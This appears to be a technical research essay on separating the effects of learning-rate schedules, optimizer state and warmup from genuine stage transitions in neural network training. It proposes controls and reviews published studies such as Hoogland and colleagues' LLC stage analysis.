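Starting the learning-rate decay at several different steps separates its effect from that of training length. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* reports such an experiment on a 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant rate, with separate decays starting after 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. The error from rounding the weights to 4 bits spiked during every decay and ended at a similar level each time, although the last decay started after about seven times as much training data as the first.

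Earlier studies had concluded that more training data makes models harder to round. When the team repeated one of those analyses with cosine schedules, rounding error grew noticeably with the amount of data. With warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed level in a 160-million-parameter one, so the schedule had confounded the earlier result. Rounding error is weak evidence of what a network has learned, but the same comparison between schedules would work for a circuit or a skill.

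Experiments that move the start of the decay should keep its length fixed. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that the time models took to leave the edge of stability grew roughly in proportion to the length of the decay. If a boundary of this kind comes 1,000 steps into a 10,000-step decay, it would come about 2,000 steps into a 20,000-step one. Someone who changed the start and the length together could wrongly conclude that the boundary had no fixed offset from the start of the decay.

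#### Branching early

Decaying the learning rate on a short branch from an early checkpoint tests whether decay is enough to produce the boundary. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tried this after examining checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model. They estimated sharpness by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. The estimate was flat while the learning rate was constant and surged when the decay began, as did the amount by which later fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations.

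They then took a checkpoint from step 3.8 million and trained two branches for 2,000 steps. One kept the learning rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. The estimated sharpness was similar in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the branches were too short or that switching to a different dataset disturbed them. They rightly don't claim to have shown causation.

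Both branches used the new data, so it could hide an effect of decay but couldn't create a difference between them. A short branch that reproduces a boundary is therefore much more informative than one that doesn't. Even the short test took more than 50 hours on four GPUs.

#### Varying the warmup

Lengthening the warmup is safer than shortening it, because a short warmup can push training past its stability limit and cause a catapult. Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026), in *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, used this control on a language model that learns to fill in masked words. In their tests, the model learned to tell words that occur in a given context from words that don't before it learned to rank the possible words by how common they are.

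With a 384-step warmup, the transitions came in the same order but were delayed by different numbers of steps. If learning-rate time determined when they all happened, every transition after the warmup would have been delayed by the same number of steps. So learning-rate time probably doesn't explain every transition, though the result comes from a single seed.

### Making checkpoints comparable

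*Through the River* points out that checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate are hard to judge before decay begins. One solution is to train a copy of each checkpoint with a decaying learning rate before measuring it, while the main run continues unchanged.

Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and each copy decays for 10% of its age. The first copy needs 500 extra steps, the second 1,000 and the last 10,000. The total is

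500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 steps

or 1.05 times the original run. With 40 checkpoints the cost would be 2.05 times the run. If each checkpoint were instead twice as old as the one before, ending at step 100,000, the copies would cost less than 0.2 times the run. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints costs almost nothing, but it can leave some jitter behind.

These decays have unequal lengths, and a 500-step decay removes less jitter in flat directions than a 10,000-step one. The early checkpoints may look worse than they should, which would exaggerate later progress. Decaying every copy for 5,000 steps takes about the same total compute, but it doubles the first checkpoint's training. Repeating a few decays at twice the length would show whether the unequal lengths affect the results.

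The evidence on how long a decay needs to be is mixed. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* found that the length of the decay affected the loss much more than whether the rate ended at zero or slightly above it. *IMU-1* (2026) reports a final training loss of 3.188 with no decay, 3.234 with a 10% decay and 3.125 with a 20% decay. It is surprising that the 10% decay did worse than no decay, and this may be noise, since the paper gives only one figure for each schedule. Wen and colleagues found that the exact length mattered little near 10% unless the decay began shortly after a loss spike, so it would be sensible to avoid checkpoints taken just after one.

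Measuring each copy both before and after its decay helps to detect anything that the decay itself taught the network.

#### Matching the loss

Another approach is to compare checkpoints from different schedules at the same loss. If a circuit appears at the same loss under every schedule, it probably forms as part of the network's overall progress and not in response to the schedule. But jitter may account for 0.07 of the loss of a checkpoint at a high learning rate, which would put that checkpoint further along than a low-rate checkpoint with the same loss. It is therefore better to match checkpoints by their loss after the learning rate has decayed.

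Even then, equal loss doesn't guarantee the same solution. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at several constant learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Higher rates changed the models' representations more and damaged their general abilities more. In *Don't Pay Attention* (2025), a language model trained at a constant rate had a higher loss than one trained with cosine decay (3.308 versus 3.218) but did slightly better on benchmarks. Matching these runs by loss would have paired checkpoints with different abilities.

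### Changing the optimizer

To test whether Adam's running averages, m and v, cause a boundary between training stages, a researcher can copy one checkpoint three times. One copy keeps its averages, another starts them from zero, and the third receives the averages from a checkpoint on the other side of the boundary. If the boundary changes with the averages even though all three copies start from the same parameters, the averages are causing it.

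The reset can itself disturb training, because Adam's first step with fresh averages moves nearly every parameter by the full learning rate. A gentler method is to set the learning rate to zero while the averages refill from new gradients. With β₂ = 0.999, the old gradients keep only 5% of their weight in v after 3,000 steps, and the parameters haven't moved. Transplanted averages can also disturb training, because if v is too small for its new parameters, the steps will be too long and may cause a spike that neither original run had.

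Replacing Adam with an optimizer that keeps no running averages is a more drastic test. If the boundary remains, the running averages are unlikely to be its cause. If it disappears, the new optimizer may have learned too slowly to reach it, so each optimizer needs its own range of learning rates. Each schedule also needs its own range, since Naganuma and colleagues, who tried 16 peak rates for every shape, found that the peak rate mattered far more than the choice between decaying schedules. If every schedule were run at the same peak rate, a transition could be missing only because that rate suited the schedule poorly.

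Numerical precision can be raised for the loss alone. Liu and colleagues removed the slingshots in their experiments by computing only the loss in float64. But changing the precision also changes the rounding, which makes two runs differ slightly, so a stage boundary may shift as if the seed had changed. Only repeated runs can distinguish such a shift from a real effect of precision.

#### Changing batch size and learning rate together

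For SGD, doubling the batch size and the learning rate together keeps the effective temperature the same, which rules out differences in noise. But this control can't show whether a boundary is fixed in learning-rate time or in examples. Each step now covers twice as much learning-rate time and uses twice as many examples, so the boundary would come after half as many steps in either case.

Adam's temperature depends on the standard deviation of the gradient noise, so keeping it constant when the batch size doubles requires a learning rate only √2 times as high. A boundary that occurs at a fixed learning-rate time then comes after 0.71 times as many steps, while one that occurs after a fixed number of examples comes after half as many. Adam's memory still covers the same number of steps and therefore twice as many examples. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.998 would bring it back to the original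 number of examples.

A real change may fit neither prediction. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head promotes "B". They varied the batch size B (in sequences) and the context length C (in tokens), and found that the heads emerged after about

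steps = 574,000/(B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps (46 million tokens) for a batch size of 16 and about 780 steps (410 million tokens) for a batch size of 512. The batch-size exponent would be 0 if the event occurred after a fixed number of steps and 1 if it occurred after a fixed number of examples. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, and results were similar across three seeds in the six settings that were repeated.

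The number of examples seen before the heads formed varied, but whether they formed at all depended on how often and how reliably the text repeated pairs of tokens. So the data could still drive a boundary that doesn't occur at a fixed number of examples.

### A small factorial design

Varying two factors in every combination reveals more than varying each alone. Suppose a run has a short warmup and a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The rate starts to fall at step 60,000, reaches a tenth of its peak at step 70,000 and stays there until step 100,000. A stage boundary appears at step 62,000, when the rate is 2.46 × 10⁻⁴.

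The researcher trains with decay starting at step 40,000, 60,000 or 80,000, and with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ or 6 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the predicted position of the boundary for the three decay starts in that order, ignoring warmup.

| What sets the boundary | Peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Peak of 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps of decay | 42,000; 62,000; 82,000 | 42,000; 62,000; 82,000 |
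| The rate falling to 2.46 × 10⁻⁴ | 42,000; 62,000; 82,000 | 46,600; 66,600; 86,600 |
| Learning-rate time | Not reached; 62,000; 61,800 | 30,900 in all three |
| Examples seen | 62,000 in all three | 62,000 in all three |

Moving the decay alone wouldn't show whether the boundary depends on the time since decay began or on the learning rate itself. With the second peak rate, these two explanations give predictions about 4,600 steps apart. The second peak rate also separates learning-rate time from examples seen, which give nearly the same prediction for the two later decays at the lower peak. All six runs use the same batch size, so separating examples from steps would take at least one more run with a different batch size.

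At each peak rate, the three runs can share one constant-rate run of 80,000 steps. The branches add 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000 steps, for a total of 200,000 instead of 300,000. For each seed, the two peak rates together take four times as many steps as the original run.

These experiments need several seeds because the timing of a transition varies by chance. Elliott and colleagues used 14 or 15 seeds for every setting of their simulated mouse, and in one setting some runs skipped a stage that others passed through. Naganuma and colleagues combined ten initializations with ten data orders in their final comparisons, so that no single initialization or data order would determine the result.

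*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* includes part of such a design, testing a sudden cut to 70% of the peak learning rate at several peak values. After the cut, training was back at the edge of stability at 26 of 36 later checkpoints when the peak was 0.008, at 7 when it was 0.004, and at none when it was 0.0005. Testing only one peak rate would have given a misleading picture of the cut's effect.

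### Whether the control creates the difference

The main objection to these experiments is that a new schedule changes the network's path through training and may lead it to a different solution. A boundary that disappears under the new schedule may therefore have been a real event in the original run.

*When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) shows how hard this is to avoid. It studies a quantity B, calculated from successive learning rates and the weight decay, that predicts whether the effective step size grows or collapses. To show that B is the cause, the paper constructs schedules that hold B at a chosen value throughout training, and accuracy changes sharply with that value. The paper concludes that B alone determines how training behaves.

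That goes too far because, when weight decay is weak, holding B at 0.99 lowers the learning rate by about 1% at every step. After 1,000 steps the rate is about 23,000 times smaller, and almost everything that depends on it has changed along with B.

Short branches reduce the problem. Two branches from the same checkpoint start with identical parameters, optimizer state and upcoming data, so any difference between them must develop after the split. If a change appears within a few hundred steps of lowering the rate and reverses soon after the rate is restored, reduced jitter is a much better explanation than a new solution. Slow changes need longer branches, which bring the problem back.

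Agreement between several controls also helps, because they disturb training in different ways. Moving the decay doesn't change early training, a longer warmup changes training from the first step, and higher numerical precision doesn't change the schedule. If a boundary behaves as one hypothesis predicts under all three controls, their side effects are unlikely to explain its position.

Ablation is the strongest test of whether the solution itself has changed, and it doesn't require comparing schedules. The researcher switches off a component, such as a few attention heads, and measures how much a particular skill declines. If switching off the same heads makes no difference before the boundary between stages but destroys the model's ability to continue repeated sequences after it, the network has come to rely on those heads. Averaging nearby checkpoints before the ablation would guard against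 jitter.

An ablation has to target a specific structure, because a general label may cover several events. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines three language models of about 1 billion parameters. In the two trained on the DCLM dataset, the induction circuit reached its full size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. Another change, in which attention heads begin to concentrate on the first token, was only half complete after 264 billion tokens in one model and 419 billion in the other. The paper notes that "the induction phase transition" could refer to either change.

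A jump in a summary measure of a network's representations during learning-rate decay wouldn't show that the network had gained or lost an ability. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), ending the decay at a higher learning rate always raised the loss, but two common measures of how the representations spread out changed inconsistently.

### Why the posterior needs its own test

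A boundary can pass every control even if it has no Bayesian counterpart. The two-weight model described earlier escapes from a saddle at a constant learning rate, without noise or Adam, and its loss drops at a fixed point in learning-rate time. But its solutions are all equally good and equally degenerate, so there is no crossing between them.

A boundary that always comes after the same number of examples is no safer to interpret as a phase transition. If the developers add new data after 50 billion tokens, the resulting change will come at that point whatever the learning rate or batch size. Shuffling the new data evenly through the whole run would show whether it caused the change. Even if the boundary remained, the network might have moved to a region with both lower loss and lower LLC.

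The controls can't detect this because they test the optimizer, not the posterior. The relevant experiment is to vary the number of distinct examples and sample the posterior at dataset sizes on both sides of the predicted crossing, as Chen and colleagues did for the pentagon and hexagon.

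## Published training stages checked against their schedules

Researchers have shown that the learning-rate schedule affects a published stage boundary if the boundary moves or disappears when they change the schedule or plot the same run on a different time axis. If the schedule could have produced the boundary but nobody has varied the schedule, an effect is possible but has not been shown. Hoogland and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they trained one transformer at a constant learning rate and another with a rate that changed at every step.

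### How they locate a boundary

The stage boundaries come from estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints. A smooth curve is fitted through the estimates, and a boundary is a point where the curve's slope against the logarithm of the step count is zero. The logarithm is used because the LLC changes less as training progresses.

At a peak or trough, the slope crosses zero and the boundary is clear. On a plateau between two falling stretches, the slope may never reach zero, so they accept a slope below a chosen tolerance if the curve is steeper on both sides. They acknowledge that the result depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the slope is taken against steps or log steps.

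Warmup affects these two kinds of boundary differently. If S is learning-rate time at step t and η is the current rate, then

slope against log steps = slope against log S × (tη/S)

The factor in brackets is positive whenever the learning rate is, so a slope of zero on one axis is also zero on the other. Changing the time axis therefore can't create or remove a peak or trough, but it can create or remove a plateau that depends on the tolerance. Suppose the slope against log S is −2 and the tolerance is 3. At a constant learning rate the factor is 1, so the slope on the other axis is also −2 and the plateau counts as a boundary. With a factor of 1.86, that slope is −3.7, which is outside the tolerance, so the plateau doesn't count as a boundary.

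Detection methods can also affect the pattern of transition times. Lakkapragada found that the durations of transitions detected from loss curves fell into three clusters, and attributes this partly to the detection method.

### A language model at a constant rate

Hoogland and colleagues' main language model has two layers and 3.4 million parameters. They trained it with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, at a constant learning rate of 0.001 for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each, without repeating any data.

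| Steps | Main change they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It starts using token positions and learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to focus on the previous token, and the estimated LLC falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the model gets better at using earlier context |
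| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change |

The run used no warmup or decay, so neither can explain these boundaries. Measurements that don't involve the LLC also support them. Near step 900, the model's predictions were closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training data, with a cross-entropy only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Removing the model's position information made almost no difference to the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. By step 17,000, the model was better at completing the name "Dursley" once it had appeared in a passage.

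A constant learning rate doesn't rule out an optimizer effect. Adam's β₂ was 0.999, so it averaged squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is close to the first stage boundary at step 900. A one-layer model also began using positions at step 900. The matching timing could come from the two models' shared training data, or from their optimizer settings if those were also the same.

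Weight decay could also change the effective learning rate. At the published settings, it shrinks the weights by 0.005% per step, which without gradient updates would leave them at 43% of their original size after 17,000 steps. Runs with a lower β₂ or no weight decay would test both possibilities. Neither effect would readily explain why particular heads start matching the current token to earlier copies of it.

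The evidence that a real change occurred is stronger than the evidence that it was a Bayesian transition. The estimated LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, but the usual trade-off requires it to rise as the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues also didn't sample the global posterior to see whether its mass moved between regions.

### A regression transformer with a changing rate

The second model has about 52,000 parameters. It sees pairs of inputs and outputs produced by a hidden linear rule and has to predict the output for a new input. Hoogland and colleagues trained it with Adam for 500,000 steps, using a one-cycle schedule that rises linearly for the first half of the run and then falls. The learning rate therefore peaks at 0.003 at step 250,000, inside the stage that runs from 126,000 to 320,000. (This reading of their training table is original, as are the calculations based on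 it below.)

The next table assumes the default settings of PyTorch's one-cycle scheduler, which starts at 1/25 of the peak learning rate and ends near zero. The last column applies to noise-driven drift along a level valley floor. The speed of this drift is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

| Stage, in steps | Learning rate at the end | Share of steps | Share of learning-rate time | Share of noise-driven drift |
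|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 0.00013 | 0.2% | 0.02% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000–40,000 | 0.00058 | 7.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 40,000–126,000 | 0.0016 | 17.2% | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| 126,000–320,000 | 0.0022 | 38.8% | 60.7% | 74.4% |
| 320,000–500,000 | Near 0 | 36.0% | 25.4% | 18.3% |

The low initial learning rate alone is unlikely to explain the first boundary. If the weights had hardly changed, the network's predictions would still be close to those at random initialization. Instead, they shrank towards zero, which is the best prediction for a network that ignores the example pairs.

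The estimated LLC rises until step 40,000 and falls over the next two stages. This decline needs more careful interpretation because the learning rate keeps rising until step 250,000, and the resulting increase in jitter could bias the estimate downwards.

The timing suggests that jitter isn't the main cause. If the estimate followed the learning rate, it should have started to rise after step 250,000. But the falling stage continued to step 320,000, when the rate was about the same as at step 177,000. The smoothing could hide a brief reversal near the peak, but probably not one lasting 70,000 steps.

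Jitter would have to be very large to explain a substantial fall in the LLC. With their sampler settings, nβ is about 67, so on a quadratic loss, jitter that adds 0.06 to the loss lowers the LLC estimate by at most about 4. That is roughly the variation they found across sampling runs with different random seeds. For comparison, noise in the regression outputs gives even a perfect predictor a loss of at least 0.125.

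An effect of the rising learning rate on curvature is harder to rule out. Between step 40,000 and the peak, Adam's stability limit falls from about 65,000 to 13,000, which could push the network into a region with lower preconditioned curvature. The measured Hessian curvature started rising at about step 120,000, well before the peak, but this doesn't rule out such an effect, because Adam's preconditioned curvature can stay at the limit while the raw curvature rises.

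The scheduler may also have changed Adam's β₁. The published settings give β₁ as 0.9, but PyTorch's one-cycle scheduler by default lowers it from 0.95 to 0.85 as the learning rate rises, then raises it again. If Hoogland and colleagues left this option on, Adam averaged gradients over about 20 steps at the start and about 7 at the peak learning rate. The stability limit at the peak would then be about 8,000, instead of 13,000 with β₁ at 0.9.

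#### Why five seeds are not enough

Hoogland and colleagues found the same five stages across five random seeds, with very little variation. But the seeds changed only the initial parameters and the order of the data, so a boundary caused by the schedule would recur as reliably as one caused by the data.

Moving the peak would separate the explanations. Suppose the learning rate peaked at step 100,000 instead of 250,000, with the same peak rate and total number of steps. The last boundary, now at step 320,000, should move as follows:

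| What sets the last boundary | Predicted step |
|---|---|
| Examples seen | 320,000 |
| Learning-rate time | 278,000 |
| A fixed delay after the peak | 170,000 |

Each original training run took between one and five hours on a TPU, so the test would take little compute. Estimating the LLC took up to another 72 CPU-hours per run.

#### Evidence from the weights

The strongest evidence that the regression network really changed comes from its layer-normalization weights. Layer normalization puts the network's internal activations on a common scale, then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. From step 40,000, many of these weights in the final layer fell to zero, and the network's output came to depend on only a few dimensions.

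This evidence doesn't depend on the LLC estimator. Jitter makes weights fluctuate, but it wouldn't by itself make a large group of them settle at zero. The network also kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. This behavioural evidence is weaker than the evidence from the weights, because a higher learning rate might hurt performance on unusual inputs through jitter alone.

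The collapse could also explain some of the fall in the LLC. If the network stops using one dimension that feeds into a linear map with 64 outputs, 64 weights no longer matter. In the simplest case, this lowers the LLC by 32. But the true LLC falls only if the dimension disappears completely. Hoogland and colleagues point out that some weights shrank without reaching zero, and that other changes may have contributed to the fall.

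Even if the collapse is real, the schedule could have determined when it happened. The network had no weight decay or dropout, so nothing in the training objective explicitly pushed these weights towards zero. Noise-driven drift is one possible cause, and about three quarters of it would occur between steps 126,000 and 320,000, when the collapse spread to earlier layers. But some layers began to change before step 40,000, when the noise would have produced less than 1% of the total drift, so drift probably isn't the whole explanation.

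The collapse probably has no Bayesian counterpart, because the loss and the estimated LLC both fell. Hoogland and colleagues likewise note that an ideal Bayesian learner wouldn't be expected to concentrate first in the more complex of two regions with the same loss.

### Transient structure during warmup

Carroll and colleagues used a longer warmup than most studies, raising the learning rate from zero to 0.003 over the first 50,000 of 150,000 steps and then holding it constant. They trained larger regression transformers on a fixed set of hidden rules. With 16 to 128 rules in the set, the networks first moved towards a method that works for new rules, then specialized in the ones they had seen.

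The turning point here is the step with the lowest loss on sequences produced by new rules. It came at step 2,570 with 16 rules and at step 14,700 with 128 rules. Both steps are well inside the warmup, but all the networks had the same schedule and initial parameters, so the schedule alone can't explain why the turning point moved.

Networks trained on 362 or more rules provide another control. They went through the same warmup but stayed close to the general method for the rest of training, so a rising learning rate doesn't by itself make a network specialize.

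Warmup does affect how large the delay appears. The turning point for 128 rules came after 5.7 times as many steps as the one for 16 rules, but after 33 times as much learning-rate time. Comparing these times with critical sample sizes requires knowing whether the change depends on the number of examples seen or on how far the optimizer has moved the parameters. A run at a constant learning rate would help, because learning-rate time would then be proportional to the number of steps.

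Carroll and colleagues used one seed for each number of rules, so some of the irregular spacing may be chance. The turning point came at step 3,180 with 32 rules, step 3,300 with 46 and step 9,200 with 64. Chance is much less likely to explain the overall pattern across many sets of rules.

### Changing the reward and the data

Elliott and colleagues also moved transitions without relying on a schedule change. They used 12 combinations of how often the cheese appeared at a random location and how strongly the reward favoured short routes.

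The mouse entered the first stage early in every setting, but left it sooner when a delay reduced the reward more. For example, if finding the cheese takes ten steps, the reward is 0.76 with a discount factor of 0.97 and 0.91 with a factor of 0.99. The lower factor led to an earlier transition because it gives short routes a greater advantage, not because it affects gradient size. Smaller rewards would tend to produce smaller gradients, which would slow plain gradient descent and make little difference to Adam.

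The mouse skipped the middle stage when the cheese appeared at random in 60% or 70% of episodes and the discount factor was 0.99. A schedule event could affect when a transition occurs, but it wouldn't readily explain why the sequence of behaviours depends on the reward and the placement of the cheese.

A schedule or optimizer effect is harder to rule out once the mouse has learned to go straight to the cheese. The estimated LLC fell gradually in the later part of this stage, while the behaviour hardly changed. Drift towards more degenerate parameters could explain the fall, as could a change in curvature that affects the estimator.

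### Plateaus calculated from a grammar

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, instead calculates where the loss should level off. The training data come from an artificial grammar with eight symbols at each level. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols at the level below, and the model predicts the last symbol of the resulting sentence.

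Consider a model trained only on groups of three that has learned to use just the previous two symbols. In Parley's grammar, 128 of the 512 possible triples are valid. Given the first two symbols of a valid triple, there are on average about 2.7 valid choices for the third. If these are equally likely, the best possible loss is about 0.91 nats, compared with 2.08 for random guessing. (This calculation follows Parley's method of counting candidates but is not a figure from the paper.)

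The measured loss levelled off near the values Parley calculated for successive stages. The learning rate can affect how soon a model reaches a plateau, and jitter can raise the loss slightly above it, but neither determines the plateau's theoretical height. When several plateaus match values calculated from the grammar, the schedule is unlikely to explain them.

Parley also tested what information the model's activations contained. Early in training, the model used nearby symbols and did much of the computation in its first few layers. Later, the middle layers represented the hidden structure of the sentence and the remaining layers refined the prediction. Choosing a different checkpoint within each stage didn't change this result qualitatively. Parley trained with Adam on new data throughout and tuned the learning rate and weight decay.

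These results establish a sequence of solutions more convincingly than a loss curve alone. They don't determine whether the posterior switches between those solutions.

### Induction heads, syntax and Pythia

Olsson and colleagues made the sudden formation of induction heads widely known in 2022. The constant-rate run from Hoogland and colleagues shows that these heads can form without warmup or decay, though schedules may still affect when they form in other models.

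Batch size and context length don't fully determine when induction heads form either. With Hoogland and colleagues' batch size and context length, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads emerge after about 1,400 steps. In the actual run, they formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The learning rate could account for some of this difference, but so could the small vocabulary or the attention-only architecture.

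*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), by Angelica Chen and colleagues, studies how language models acquire syntax. According to a summary by Hoogland and colleagues, two measures of complexity spiked as attention patterns that follow sentence structure emerged. One was the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. Like curvature, it can change with the learning rate even when the model computes the same function. The other was the intrinsic dimension of the model's embeddings, or how many dimensions their variation effectively occupies. The attention patterns are more direct evidence of a new internal structure than either measure.

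The clearest example of a schedule effect is the break in Pythia's loss curve near the end of warmup, which largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues plotted the loss against learning-rate time. Other changes in Pythia near that point could still be real, such as the formation of a new circuit, but identifying one would require evidence from the network's behaviour or internal structure.

The table compares these claims. "Not excluded" doesn't mean that a schedule effect is likely, only that the available controls leave it possible.

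| Study | Optimizer and schedule | Boundaries | Nearby schedule event | Controls | Schedule effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | AdamW, constant rate | Steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 | None | Five seeds, position ablation | Excluded, but not an optimizer effect |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | Adam, one-cycle | Steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 | Peak at step 250,000 | Five seeds, direct weight measurements | Not excluded, especially for timing |
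| Carroll and colleagues | Adam, warmup then constant | Steps 2,570 to 14,700 for 16 to 128 rules | Warmup until step 50,000 | Different numbers of rules | Excluded as the only cause, but not for timing |
| Elliott and colleagues | Policy gradient | Vary with the reward and data | None identified | 12 settings, 14 or 15 seeds each | Unlikely for the sequence of behaviours |
| Parley | Adam, tuned rate | Between calculated loss plateaus | None identified | Two kinds of training data, internal probes | Unlikely for the plateau heights |
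| Liu and colleagues, Pythia | Adam, warmup then cosine | Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 | Warmup ends at step 1,430 | Same losses plotted against learning-rate time | Shown for the break in the loss curve |
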